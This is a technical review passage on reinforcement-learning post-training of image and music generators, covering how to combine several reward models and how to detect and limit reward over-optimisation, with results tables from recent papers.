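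Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AdvDMD* that the reward was unreliable early in training, when the generator and discriminator were both still poor. Their generators make an image in two or four steps, and they improve them with other losses before relying on GRPO. In GRPO, a single reward for the final image doesn't show which steps helped. Their discriminator can score noisy, half-finished images, so they give each step its own reward.

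On DPG-Bench, a test of how well images follow detailed prompts, a four-step version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained with the discriminator as its only reward scored 84.06. The ordinary 40-step model scored 84.55, and a four-step model trained without GRPO scored 82.38. Adding a human preference score and a CLIP score to the discriminator reward gave the best result, 84.65.

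## Combining several rewards

A preference model can give a high score to an attractive image that leaves out half of what the prompt describes, while a checklist can pass a dull image that includes everything. Training on both should help, because an output then has to do well on each to earn a high reward. The usual way to combine rewards is to add or average them. For example, the image generator in *Unified Multimodal Autoregressive Modeling with Shared Context-Visual Tokenizer is Key to Unification* (2026) was trained on the average of four rewards, each scaled to between 0 and 1. Adding or averaging is simple and sometimes works, but it can lose much of the information in the separate rewards.

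### How a weighted sum goes wrong

The most obvious problem is that rewards use different scales. CLAP scores lie between 0 and 1, while Audiobox's production quality score goes up to 10. Suppose two clips for the same prompt differ by 0.1 in CLAP score and by 0.5 in production quality. A plain sum gives the production quality difference five times the influence, even if 0.1 is a large gap for CLAP and 0.5 is a small one for production quality. Dividing production quality by 10 doesn't fix this, because most of its scores lie between 5 and 7 and the two rewards would still vary by different amounts.

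*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding rewards before GRPO normalises them also loses information. Suppose there are two outputs and two pass-or-fail rewards, and the first output fails both tests. If the second output passes one test, the totals are 0 and 1, and GRPO gives advantages of −1 and 1. If it passes both, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are still −1 and 1. Normalising each reward separately and then adding the results gives −2 and 2 in the second case, so an output that passes both tests influences training more than an output that passes only one.

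Weighting the rewards may not balance them either. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that language models often concentrated on the easiest reward even when a harder one had a larger weight. They therefore counted the easy reward only when the hard one reached a threshold. An image generator could, for instance, get credit for beauty only if the picture contains most of what the user requested. They did not test this method on images or sound.

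Many outputs also give no information about some of the rewards. A picture of a cat with no lettering can't show whether the generator spells well. In *MARBLE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on five rewards, including text accuracy and GenEval, and found that the update from a weighted sum of the rewards worked against at least one of them in 80% of the batches they measured.

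Their method, MARBLE, computes a separate gradient for each reward, scales each gradient to length 1 and chooses weights $\alpha_k$ that are positive or zero and add up to 1, so as to minimise

$$\Big\|\sum_k \alpha_k\,\hat g_k\Big\|^2 .$$

Suppose the gradients of two rewards point 120 degrees apart, and the first is ten times as long as the second. Their plain sum points away from the second gradient, so following it makes the second reward worse. After scaling, the formula gives each gradient a weight of 0.5, and the weighted sum improves both rewards. To save computing time, the method recalculates the weights only every ten steps.

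The results fit the theory less well than one might expect:

| How the five rewards were combined | GenEval | Text accuracy | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.92 | 0.91 | 21.53 | 1.16 |
| Separate normalisation, equal weights | 0.86 | 0.89 | 22.64 | 1.45 |
| MARBLE | 0.93 | 0.96 | 22.62 | 1.52 |

The weighted sum came close to MARBLE on GenEval and fell furthest behind on the two preference models, one of which (ImageReward) was not used in training. If its main problem were diluting specialised rewards, it should have done worst on GenEval and text accuracy. Normalising each reward separately and weighting them equally recovered most of the loss on the preference models, which suggests that much of MARBLE's advantage comes from normalisation. MARBLE's changing weights mostly helped the specialised skills.

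### The Arena recipe

Ban and colleagues, at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Arena, a company that ranks AI models by users' votes, combined four kinds of reward, each meant to catch what the others miss. They normalised the rewards separately and weighted them equally.

Arena's users choose between two images made from the same prompt. To build a preference model, the group took about five million of these votes, cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on images from more than 100 generators, and removed those from careless voters. They then trained Qwen3.6, a 27-billion-parameter vision-language model, on the remaining votes with the Bradley-Terry loss.

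**A checklist for requested content.** Gemini 3 Pro split each of 10,000 training prompts into an average of 18 yes-or-no questions. Some questions depend on others. For example, if the image has no mandala, the judge (another copy of Qwen3.6) doesn't need to check whether the mandala is symmetrical, and the software counts the symmetry question as a "no". As in RubricRL, the reward is the share of questions answered "yes".

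This checklist has a loophole. One prompt asked for children's toys to appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, but a generator trained on the preference model and the checklist added a solid wooden horse to the table, presumably because a solid toy is easier to recognise.

One checklist covers unwanted additions, with questions such as whether the background is plain or whether the image is free of prominent objects that nobody requested. Applying it to every prompt made pictures too bare, and in one case reduced a background to flat white. The group therefore had Gemini 3.1 Pro label each prompt as strict, neutral or open, and used the checklist only for the 3,140 strict ones. For example, a request for a spaceship with no background is strict, while "cat in red moccasins" is open. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts themselves and agreed with Gemini on whether a prompt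 was strict in 89.5% of cases.

**Detectors of known exploits.** After a first round of training, the group examined 205 failures and found that the generator repeatedly added garbled lettering and made images photorealistic when the prompt asked for another style. A judge can spot garbled lettering in a single image. Too much realism is harder to define, so the judge compares the new image with one that the base model made from the same prompt. The realism detector applies only if the prompt specifies a style other than photography.

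The software then puts the preference score and the two checklist scores on a common scale. It calculates a normalised score, $z$, for each reward using GRPO's formula for advantages, but with the mean and standard deviation of the whole batch (24 images for each of 48 prompts). Liu, Dong and colleagues instead normalise within each prompt, as ordinary GRPO does, which can magnify tiny differences. Using the whole batch avoids this, but a reward that varies mainly from prompt to prompt then has little influence on which image scores highest within a prompt.

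### The veto

Adding a reward for passing a detector creates a new target that the generator can exploit. For example, it can earn a reward for avoiding garbled lettering by leaving out all lettering. Normalisation can also make the penalty for failing very large. If nine images in ten pass, a pass is worth about 0.33 after normalisation and a failure −3, which is enough to outweigh almost anything else about the picture.

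Ban and colleagues use the detectors as a veto on the preference score:

$$\bar z_{\text{pref}}=z_{\text{pref}}-v\,\max(z_{\text{pref}},0),$$

where $v$ is 1 if any applicable detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise. With an exploit, a normalised preference reward of 1.5 becomes 0, while one of −0.5 stays at −0.5. Passing the detectors earns nothing. The total reward is

$$R=\bar z_{\text{pref}}+z_{\text{content}}+g\,z_{\text{additions}},$$

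where $g$ is 1 for strict prompts and 0 for all others. Take an image with normalised scores of 1.5 for preference, 0.4 for requested content and −0.3 for unwanted additions. On a strict prompt, it gets 1.6. If a detector finds an exploit, it gets 0.1. On an open prompt with no exploit, it gets 1.9.

A vetoed image can therefore still have a positive reward. But DiffusionNFT compares each image with others for the same prompt. If most of the others score above 0.1, training moves the generator away from the vetoed image.

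The last step combines two trained generators instead of two rewards. One was trained with the detectors and the other without them. Each consists of the frozen base model and a LoRA adapter, which is a small set of learned changes to the model's weights. The group averaged the two sets of changes and added the result to the base model, without further training.

### What each part added

The group trained FLUX.2-dev with the Arena preference model, and again with PickScore in its place. Gemini 3.5 Flash then compared each trained generator's images with the base model's on 1,000 prompts, seeing every pair in both orders. GPT-5.4 repeated the comparisons. The figures are win rates, so 0.5 means no overall improvement:

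| Reward used in training | Gemini, Arena model | Gemini, PickScore | GPT-5.4, Arena model | GPT-5.4, PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content checklist alone | 0.366 | 0.366 | 0.367 | 0.367 |
| Preference alone | 0.507 | 0.461 | 0.417 | 0.517 |
| Preference and content checklist | 0.589 | 0.577 | 0.557 | 0.537 |
| Adding the checklist for unwanted additions | 0.642 | 0.581 | 0.561 | 0.611 |
| Adding the detectors and veto | 0.635 | 0.571 | 0.567 | 0.585 |
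| Average of the last two generators | 0.660 | 0.626 | 0.572 | 0.623 |

There is a strong case for combining a preference model with a content checklist. Together they beat the base model in all four columns, whereas the checklist alone made the images clearly worse and the preference model alone did little or harmed them.

The evidence for the checklist of unwanted additions is more mixed. Using it added 5.3 percentage points in the first column and 7.4 in the last, but only 0.4 in each of the others. Each Gemini figure has a sampling error of about ±2.5 points. Gemini models also wrote the checklists used in training, so the Gemini judge may apply similar criteria for following a prompt.

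Training with the detectors didn't raise the win rate by itself. The generator trained with them won more often on requested content and clean lettering, while the other won more often on composition and style. The two generators clearly lost to the base model on 204 and 234 prompts, but both lost on only 92. These differences probably explain why averaging the two generators helped in all four columns.

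The group also replaced parts of the recipe one at a time. These are Gemini's win rates, with the Arena preference model first and PickScore second:

| Part of the recipe | Alternative | Group's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist for unwanted additions | All prompts: 0.605, 0.520 | Strict prompts only: 0.642, 0.581 |
| Detectors | All prompts: 0.559, 0.570 | Applicable prompts only: 0.635, 0.571 |
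| Use of the detectors' results | Added reward: 0.526, 0.419 | Veto: 0.635, 0.571 |
| Averaging | Two checkpoints from one run: 0.644, 0.561 | Two runs with different rewards: 0.660, 0.626 |

The veto makes the biggest difference, including in GPT-5.4's evaluations, where it gained 9 and 17 points over adding the detectors' results to the reward. The comparison of averaging methods is cleaner with PickScore, where both versions used the same merging formula, than with the Arena model, where the formulas differed slightly.

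More preference data helped, though with diminishing returns. With the preference, content and unwanted-additions rewards, the win rate was 0.537 when the preference model was trained on about 10,000 votes, 0.607 with 100,000, 0.611 with 500,000 and 0.642 with the full set. A team with 100,000 votes could expect about three quarters of the full improvement over the base model. The choice of training prompts also mattered. A run on 100,000 unfiltered prompts did 3.6 points worse than one on 10,000 prompts that the group had screened for clear, detailed descriptions. With only 1,000 prompts and the public PickScore model, the final averaged generator reached 0.615.

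### A second generator, and the limits of the evidence

Ideogram 4 was already the highest-ranked open image generator on Arena's leaderboard, so it had less room to improve. Training damaged its lettering, and the group added a reward for text accuracy to every run. A model transcribes the lettering without seeing the prompt, and software compares the result with the requested words. Images whose prompts request no text don't receive this reward, which avoids penalising them for a test that doesn't apply.

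With the Arena preference model and Gemini as judge, the win rates against the base model were 0.266 for preference alone, 0.401 with the content checklist, and 0.553 with the checklist for unwanted additions as well. The order matches the results for FLUX.2-dev. With GPT-5.4 as judge, the middle version's win rate was 0.579, so the two judges disagreed on whether it beat the base model. Both judges rated the last version better than the base model. The group saw no clear exploits in that version and didn't train one with detectors.

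The main weakness is that every result comes from one training run with one random seed. The group also saved five checkpoints per run and reported the one that did best on the same 1,000 prompts, which makes all the trained models look somewhat better than they are. To check this, they tested the chosen checkpoints of FLUX.2-dev on 791 prompts from another benchmark. The final generator's win rate fell from 0.660 to 0.601. The version trained with preference and the content checklist scored 0.556, and adding the checklist for unwanted additions raised this only to 0.563. The group suggests that these prompts are simpler and leave less for a checklist to correct. Arena's users also preferred the trained models in blind votes, which is better evidence than either judge's scores.

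An earlier recipe, published with DiffusionNFT, switches between sets of rewards in five stages. It did badly in these tests, with a win rate of 0.290 on FLUX.2-dev. A recipe of this kind came close to MARBLE in Zhao and colleagues' experiments on Stable Diffusion 3.5, but the two papers measured success differently. Zhao and colleagues used automatic scores, five of which were also rewards in training. A generator can do well on these scores without its images looking better to a judge that compares them as a whole.

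### Averaging song generators

Music researchers have tried averaging models as a replacement for combining rewards. Lei, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LeVo*, wanted a song generator to sing the right lyrics, follow its prompt and sound more musical. They trained a separate copy for each goal with DPO and averaged the three sets of weights. They also trained one copy on all the preference pairs mixed together:

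| Training | Errors in sung lyrics | Match to text prompt | Predicted enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 0.31 | 7.70 |
| Lyrics only | 6.5% | 0.30 | 7.72 |
| Prompt match only | 10.3% | 0.34 | 7.75 |
| Musicality only | 11.2% | 0.32 | 7.78 |
| All pairs mixed | 7.5% | 0.33 | 7.76 |
| Average of three models | 7.2% | 0.34 | 7.78 |

The average kept nearly all of each specialist's gain, but it was only slightly better than mixing the pairs, which needs one training run instead of three. The practical advantage of averaging is that a team can change the balance after training by using different weights in the average.

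In *DiffRhythm 2*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had less success averaging four specialists. The averaged model made errors in 18% of the lyrics' sounds and scored 3.57 for musicality on SongEval, compared with 27% and 3.46 before training. They then trained two models instead, each on a pair of goals, using songs that did well on both as the preferred examples. Averaging those two reduced the error rate to 13% and raised the musicality score to 3.93. An average of four models includes only a quarter of each specialist's changes, which may be too little if the others don't make similar changes. Arena's two generators shared most of their rewards, so averaging them was less risky.

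Other methods keep a single model and change the rewards during training. *LeVo 2* (2026) trains first for control and lyrics, then for artistic expression, while *ReCAST* (2026) varies each reward's weight across the denoising steps.

### Music pairs that win on every reward

DPO requires only a label for which of two clips is better, so a team can avoid choosing weights by using pairs in which one clip scores higher on every reward. *MR-FLOWDPO* (Ziv, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this for instrumental music with three rewards: CLAP score for match to the text, Audiobox's production quality, and a new measure called semantic consistency.

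They introduced the third reward because their generator's rhythm tended to drift. It uses HuBERT, an audio model that learns by predicting hidden parts of a recording, which they retrained on music. They grouped its embeddings into 1,024 clusters of similar sounds. At each moment $t$ of a clip, the software turns the similarity between the embedding and each cluster's centre into a probability, and the score is the average logarithm of the highest one:

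$$\bar p=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_c\,\log p(c\mid x,t).$$

A clip scores well if each moment clearly resembles one familiar kind of sound. The formula doesn't compare one moment with the next, so any information about continuity has to come from HuBERT's embeddings, which take the surrounding music into account. The group nevertheless describes the score as a measure of how plausible the whole sequence is. Silence and noise can also score highly, so the group discarded clips with extreme values.

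For each of 20,000 prompts, the generator made 16 clips. Two clips formed a training pair if one beat the other on one reward by a margin larger than 95% of all differences, and on the other two rewards by at least the median difference. So a clip that sounded much cleaner than another but matched the prompt less well was not paired with it. This left 90,000 pairs, and each reward supplied the largest required margin in a third of them. Because the rule is strict, a team with fewer clips might prefer the majority vote between rewards that *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes.

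The group also wrote the preferred clip's three scores into its prompt during training. When generating new music, they put very high scores in the prompt to ask for a clip of that standard.

Adding the rewards one at a time shows why they wanted all three. The rhythm column gives the standard deviation of the tempo across a clip, in beats per minute, so lower is steadier. Lower is also better for FAD:

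| Rewards | Production quality | CLAP score | Rhythm | FAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.58 | 0.33 | 7.77 | 0.78 |
| Text match | 7.80 | 0.38 | 8.40 | 1.04 |
| Text match and production quality | 8.33 | 0.35 | 8.06 | 1.99 |
| All three | 8.26 | 0.37 | 6.00 | 1.76 |

Without the consistency reward, the rhythm became less steady. Using Audiobox's enjoyment score as the third reward instead raised the tempo variation to 8.19. However, the consistency reward could work against a team that wants looser drumming.

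Requiring a win on every reward raised production quality from 7.99 to 8.26 and reduced tempo variation from 6.84 to 6.00. But the stricter pairs seem to have moved the music further from real recordings, since FAD without that requirement was 0.76, slightly better than the base model's. On another set of prompts, FAD rose from 2.70 to 6.47.

Listeners preferred the trained model to the base model. On 100 prompts, its wins exceeded its losses by 25 percentage points overall and by 20 for musicality, each with a margin of error of about 12 points. For MelodyFlow, a larger generator, the overall lead was 17 points, with almost no change in how well the music matched the text.

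Ziv and colleagues also compared their automatic pairs with 32,000 pairs judged by people. Training on the same number of each gave similar scores. Automatic pairs are far cheaper, but two of the scores also served as rewards for the automatic pairs, so the comparison may have missed improvements that only the human judgements would bring.

### Choosing outputs without training

A combined reward is also useful without any fine-tuning. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *SCORE*, used one to choose among several outputs from an unchanged text-to-audio generator. They normalised CLAP score and production quality with means and standard deviations from a training dataset, then added them:

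$$R=\alpha\,z_{\text{CLAP}}+(1-\alpha)\,z_{\text{PQ}}.$$

A clip might score one standard deviation above average on CLAP and half a standard deviation below average on production quality. Its combined reward is then −0.125 when $\alpha=0.25$, 0.25 when $\alpha=0.5$ and 0.625 when $\alpha=0.75$.

The simplest use is to keep the best of several clips, as Ma, Xia and colleagues did with CMI-RM. A more elaborate search checks unfinished clips during denoising, discards the weak ones and replaces them with slightly altered copies of the strong ones. The results on 944 descriptions of everyday sounds were:

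| Method | Basis for selection | CLAP score | Production quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clip | None | 0.65 | 5.73 |
| Best of several | CLAP alone | 0.72 | 5.81 |
| Best of several | Production quality alone | 0.67 | 6.32 |
| Best of several | Combined, $\alpha=0.5$ | 0.71 | 6.21 |
| Search | Combined ranks | 0.71 | 6.16 |
| Search | Combined, $\alpha=0.25$ | 0.69 | 6.47 |
| Search | Combined, $\alpha=0.5$ | 0.72 | 6.34 |
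| Search | Combined, $\alpha=0.75$ | 0.74 | 6.09 |

The combination kept most of the gain that each reward gave alone. In the search, it did slightly better than adding up each clip's rank on the two rewards, perhaps because ranks don't show how far apart the scores are. When the group picked the best finished clip instead, the two methods gave almost the same result.

Selection takes extra computing time for every output, but it is an easy way to test a combination of rewards before training on it. A team can generate a few dozen clips per prompt once, rank the same clips with different weights and listen to the top-ranked ones. If those sound wrong, training on that combination would probably make the problem worse.

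## Noticing and limiting over-optimisation

A reward can rank the base model's outputs correctly and still fail in training, because training moves the generator towards outputs unlike any the team tested the reward on. Suppose people like more colour in a picture up to a point, so that their liking for a picture with saturation $s$ is $2s-s^2$. The base model's pictures have saturations between 0 and 0.5, and the reward is $s$. The reward puts every pair of these pictures in the right order. But liking peaks at $s=1$, and at $s=2$ people like the picture no more than a grey one, while the reward is still rising.

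In this example, the reward favours the flaw, but over-optimisation can also affect properties that the reward doesn't measure. McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026) point out in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* that nothing holds such properties in place once pretraining ends. Flow-GRPO makes this worse because it learns from random noise, so only a small part of each update raises the reward and the rest pushes the generator in arbitrary directions. The paper's alternative makes two images from the same starting noise, with small random differences during generation, and moves every denoising step towards the image with the higher reward.

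The group trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with both methods, using PickScore plus a judge's score for prompt match as the reward and no KL penalty. After about 500 epochs, Flow-GRPO's images began to change style at random and show grid-like patterns. The new method never produced these patterns in equally long runs, so the reward alone can't explain them. But the new method still over-optimised. Its images looked best around epoch 200, then lost variety and grew steadily more saturated.

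### Common signs

Colour and surface usually change first. *NormGuard* (2026) lists over-sharpening, colour bias and unnatural lighting among the effects of training on PickScore or HPS. Together, these effects can make a picture look glossy.

Over-optimisation can also change what the pictures show. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), a generator late in training added people to scenes whose prompts mentioned none, because the reward model tended to score pictures with people higher. It also drifted towards an anime style when the prompt didn't ask for a photograph. When Zhu and colleagues rewarded legible lettering, one run ended up producing plain text on flat backgrounds. In the same study, DiffusionNFT raised text accuracy from the base model's 0.59 to 0.97, but its ImageReward score on separate prompts fell from 0.87 to −0.81.

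The other common sign is sameness. In music, this often means simpler material, such as the few safe chords that Wu, Brade and colleagues' accompanist repeated. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) distinguishes "semantic collapse", in which images no longer show recognisable content, from "diversity collapse", in which they become too alike. A score for prompt match can detect semantic collapse but not diversity collapse.

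Many of these signs are harmless in a single output but suspicious when they keep recurring, such as a person in every street scene. It therefore helps to look at many outputs side by side.

### What different rewards do to the same generator

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained Janus-Pro, which makes images token by token, with four rewards:

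- HPSv2, the preference model.
- An object detector that looks for the objects named in the prompt.
- A model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.
- HPSv2 and the detector together.

Training with HPSv2 as the reward produced vivid backgrounds and striking colours. The HPSv2 and aesthetic scores rose while object accuracy and prompt match got worse, and the measures began to collapse soon after step 1,200 of a planned 3,000. The two prompt-match rewards instead produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects, presumably because a lone object in a plain setting is easier to detect. With these rewards, aesthetic and image-quality scores fell.

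Combining HPSv2 with the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the pictures were still oversaturated. All four rewards also left structural faults, such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

To see why, the group collected 202 pairs of images, each with an intact and a faulty image for the same prompt. HPSv2 scored the intact image higher in 108 pairs and the faulty one higher in 94, which is little better than guessing. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. Neither reward did much to discourage structural faults, so combining them could do little to reduce these faults.

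### ArtifactReward

Hong and colleagues' remedy is an extra reward called ArtifactReward. They ask a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. The model's weights stay fixed, and the training changes only the wording of the question.

It starts with a one-line question and about 200 images labelled as faulty or intact. The procedure picks out images that the judge gets wrong, uses a language model to work out what the question lacks, and generates new versions. It keeps the versions that predict the labels best and repeats the process. The question they give as an example of the result mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and tells the judge to disregard deliberate artistic styles. The reward is

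$$R=\frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}},$$

where $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$ are the probabilities the judge gives to each answer. With probabilities of 0.2 for "yes" and 0.6 for "no", the reward is 0.75.

ArtifactReward's accuracy on the 202 pairs was 80%, counting ties as half. The best of eight existing rewards, ImageReward, reached 68%. The 80% figure would overstate ArtifactReward's accuracy if any of those images had also been used to develop the question.

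The group then added ArtifactReward to each training run, and GPT-4o scored the resulting images on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require general knowledge. Each cell gives the score without ArtifactReward, then with it:

| Reward | Realism, 1B generator | Aesthetics, 1B | Realism, 7B generator | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPSv2 | 0.45, 0.58 | 0.61, 0.55 | 0.47, 0.66 | 0.65, 0.58 |
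| Detector | 0.41, 0.56 | 0.44, 0.51 | 0.52, 0.63 | 0.54, 0.55 |
| Prompt-match model | 0.48, 0.56 | 0.51, 0.51 | 0.58, 0.64 | 0.60, 0.58 |
| HPSv2 and detector | 0.48, 0.58 | 0.60, 0.52 | 0.57, 0.65 | 0.68, 0.59 |

Realism improved in every run, but aesthetic scores fell in most of those that included HPSv2 or used the larger generator. Hong and colleagues attribute the drop to less exaggerated colour. That is plausible, but the images were judged by GPT-4o rather than by people, so they may also have become less attractive.

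The table also shows that a flawed reward doesn't always do harm overall. Every reward made the smaller generator's images more realistic than the base model's, even without ArtifactReward. With the larger generator, HPSv2 and the detector each made its images less realistic. The smaller model may have been weak enough that almost any reward helped.

### A piano model trained on predicted enjoyment

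Jonason, Casini and Sturm (2025) ran a similar experiment with music in *SMART*. Their generator writes piano pieces as MIDI, a format that stores the pitch, timing and loudness of notes instead of sound. Software plays each piece with recorded samples of a Yamaha piano. The reward is the Audiobox Aesthetics score for enjoyment of the content, based on the first ten seconds.

Training used GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.04. Each update used eight prompts, with eight pieces per prompt, and each prompt specified only a time signature and a tempo. The 200 updates took 50 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

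All four Audiobox scores rose, although only one was used as the reward. The group's measurements also showed that the trained model wrote more notes, played several at once more often and left fewer beats empty. It used a wider range of pitches, with more notes in the low octaves, and seemed to use more notes from outside the scale. It played more softly on average but varied more in loudness. The group thought the music had fewer pauses and more dynamics.

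In a small listening study, 14 people from a computer science department rated excerpts on a scale of 1 to 10, half from each model. The trained model's excerpts scored 1.22 points higher on average (p = 0.002). The researchers excluded ratings for four prompts on which the base model produced silence, so total silence doesn't explain the gain, but having fewer nearly empty pieces may explain part of it.

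The trained model's pieces often scored higher than recordings of real pianists, including Oscar Peterson and Vladimir Ashkenazy. Jonason and colleagues take this as a limitation of Audiobox, not as evidence that the model plays better, and their other measurements support that view. Changing the piano samples raised the average enjoyment score for the same ten pieces from 5.35 to 6.60. For production quality, Audiobox gave silence 6.74 and a recording of a Mozart sonata 6.71, so a generator trained on that score might learn to produce silence.

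They then continued for 1,000 updates, first with the KL penalty and then without it. The reward kept rising, but the pieces became more alike. To show this, the group averaged the notes of 1,000 pieces on a grid of pitch and time. The average showed distinct patterns, whereas varied pieces would have produced a blur. The listening study covered only the 200-update model, so it isn't known whether people would enjoy a single piece from the longer runs less, though they probably would if they heard ten in a row.

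### Why the judge behind the reward can't certify the gain

We can treat a judge's score as true quality plus an error, and training raises both. Suppose the two vary equally and independently among a generator's outputs, each following a bell curve. Outputs that score 2 points above average will then be, on average, only 1 point better in quality, with error making up the other point. Rescoring them with the same judge won't reveal the error, because they will still score 2 points above average.

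Testing on new prompts shows whether what the generator learned carries over, but it doesn't solve this problem, because a judge that overrates bright pictures will overrate them for new prompts too. This is how Music Flamingo's rubric scores could rise while the outside measures fell.

A different evaluator helps to the extent that its errors differ from the reward's. McAllister and colleagues found that HPSv2 gave much the same results as PickScore in their runs. Both models start from CLIP and learn from people's choices between images, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated evaluators. Passaro and colleagues are stricter when they compare methods, and don't count any measure whose encoder is the same as, or closely related to, one used in the reward.

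An outside evaluator can also gradually lose its independence. If a team tries 30 training recipes and keeps the one with the highest outside score, it has optimised for that score too.

### A monitoring procedure

Before training, a team should choose at least one outside evaluator for each quality it cares about, such as prompt match, technical quality and general appeal, and score the base model with all of them. It should also test the reward on a few extreme cases, including admired real works, silence, noise and blank images. If silence scores higher than an admired piece of music, the reward needs fixing. Later in the run, outputs that score above the admired works are a reason to suspect over-optimisation.

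Each part of a combined reward needs its own graph during training, because a graph of the total could hide a fall in one part. In McAllister and colleagues' runs, PickScore began to fall once the colours became excessive, even though it was part of the reward.

Diversity needs a separate measurement, because a preference model scores images one at a time. A common choice for images is DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgements of visual similarity. If $\bar z$ is the average of the images' DreamSim embeddings, each scaled to length 1, then

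$$D=1-\|\bar z\|^2 .$$

$D$ is 0 when all the images are identical, and 0.5 when half share one embedding and the other half share another at right angles to it. The team should compute $D$ across many outputs of the same prompt, to check whether different seeds still give different pictures, and across prompts, to check whether everything is drifting into one style. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) reports both, using a different distance measure.

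Some loss of diversity is acceptable. When sampled without classifier-free guidance, McAllister and colleagues' base model produced very varied images, partly because many of them were poor or ignored the prompt.

Checkpoints should be frequent, since problems can appear and disappear quickly. Images from one of the Flow-GRPO runs had strong horizontal stripes at epoch 830 and none at epoch 835. Frequent checkpoints also let researchers compare methods at the same reward. Passaro and colleagues wanted to compare generators at a GenEval score of 0.95, but one generator jumped from 0.94 to 0.97 between two checkpoints, so they had to use the checkpoint at 0.94.

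The team should write down its stopping rule before the run, so that a rising reward doesn't influence the rule. For example, it could stop when scores from two outside evaluators have fallen at three checks in a row, or when diversity within prompts drops below half the base model's, and then return to the last checkpoint before the decline. The limits should depend on how much the measures normally fluctuate. Requiring 90% of the base model's diversity would end most runs early, since Flow-GRPO retained only about half at a GenEval score of 0.95 (0.155 against 0.302). The final test should use prompts that were not used to choose the checkpoint.

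Finally, someone has to look at or listen to the outputs at every check. Using the same prompts and seeds each time makes gradual changes easier to notice, and mixing in unlabelled base-model outputs guards against wishful thinking. With music, the listener should hear whole pieces, because Audiobox was trained on ten-second excerpts and its score won't reflect a theme that never develops.

### Remedies and their costs

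Stopping training earlier is the least demanding remedy, since it saves computing time and gives up only the reward that further training would have gained. In *SMART*, listeners' ratings improved after 200 updates, before the loss of variety seen at 1,000. Early stopping works only if the flaw grows during training and at least one evaluator or person detects it. It won't remove a flaw that appears as early as the improvement does.

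A KL penalty allows longer training. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, adding the penalty when Flow-GRPO trained on text accuracy lowered accuracy only from 0.93 to 0.92 but raised ImageReward on separate prompts from 0.58 to 0.95. The main drawback is slower learning. McAllister and colleagues also found that the penalty preserved diversity but lowered prompt match and preference scores.

Zhu and colleagues reduce the delay by multiplying the penalty for each image by that image's reward, scaled to between 0 and 1. An image with a scaled reward of 0.2 gets a fifth of the full penalty, so the generator can move away from poor outputs quickly while staying close to the base model where it already does well. Even so, a penalty may only postpone over-optimisation. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* describes both the KL penalty and tighter clipping as delaying its start.

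Tuning the penalty also has limited benefit. Passaro and colleagues varied its strength in RAM, a method that, like DiffusionNFT, adds fresh noise to finished samples and trains on them. Only one of the four strengths reached a GenEval score of 0.96 with all three random seeds. One weaker and one stronger penalty stopped at 0.95, and the strongest stopped at 0.94.

Their own method adds a reward that depends on the whole group of outputs for a prompt. In the main version, based on the maximum mean discrepancy, output $x$ receives

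$$r(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[d(x,x')\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[d(x,y)\big],$$

where $x'$ is another output of the current generator, $y$ is an output of the base model and $d$ is a distance. The first term rewards an output for being different from its neighbours. The second penalises it for being far from what the base model would make.

For example, suppose each output is a single number, the base model makes −1, 0 and 1, and the current generator makes 1, 1, 1 and 0. The output at 0 is on average 1 away from the generator's other outputs and 2/3 away from the base model's, so it scores 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. Each output at 1 is on average 1/3 away from the generator's other outputs and 1 away from the base model's, so it scores 1/3 − 1 = −2/3. After subtracting the group's average, the output at 0 has 0.75 and each output at 1 has −0.25. The software multiplies these values by a chosen weight and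 adds them to the advantages from the main reward.

This version measures distance between the generator's own compressed codes, so it needs no separate encoder, and eight base-model images per prompt are enough. A second version uses the Fréchet distance. A third uses DreamSim and only pushes outputs apart, without pulling them towards the base model. The table compares them with the most diverse setting of the KL penalty alone that reached the same reward. Drift is the FID between the trained and base models' images for the same prompt, so lower is closer:

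| Method | Diversity at GenEval 0.96 | Drift | Diversity at text accuracy 0.96 | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.302 | – | 0.258 | – |
| KL penalty alone | 0.174 | 120 | 0.192 | 137 |
| With maximum mean discrepancy | 0.196 | 111 | 0.197 | 125 |
| With Fréchet distance | 0.193 | 112 | 0.213 | 121 |
| With DreamSim | 0.225 | 114 | 0.224 | 136 |

The largest gain in diversity, 29%, comes from the version that rewards DreamSim diversity directly. The group measured this gain with a different branch of DreamSim from the one used in training, but both branches learned from the same kind of human judgements. The other two versions' gains of 11% to 13% on GenEval are a safer estimate. Even the best version lost a quarter of the base model's diversity on GenEval.

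The method adds only 3% to 9% to the time per training step, and ImageReward and PickScore scores stayed similar. It has a second weight to tune alongside the KL coefficient, and it preserves the base model's biases along with its variety. Passaro and colleagues tested it only with object and text-accuracy rewards. It should also help with preference-model rewards, but nobody seems to have shown this yet.

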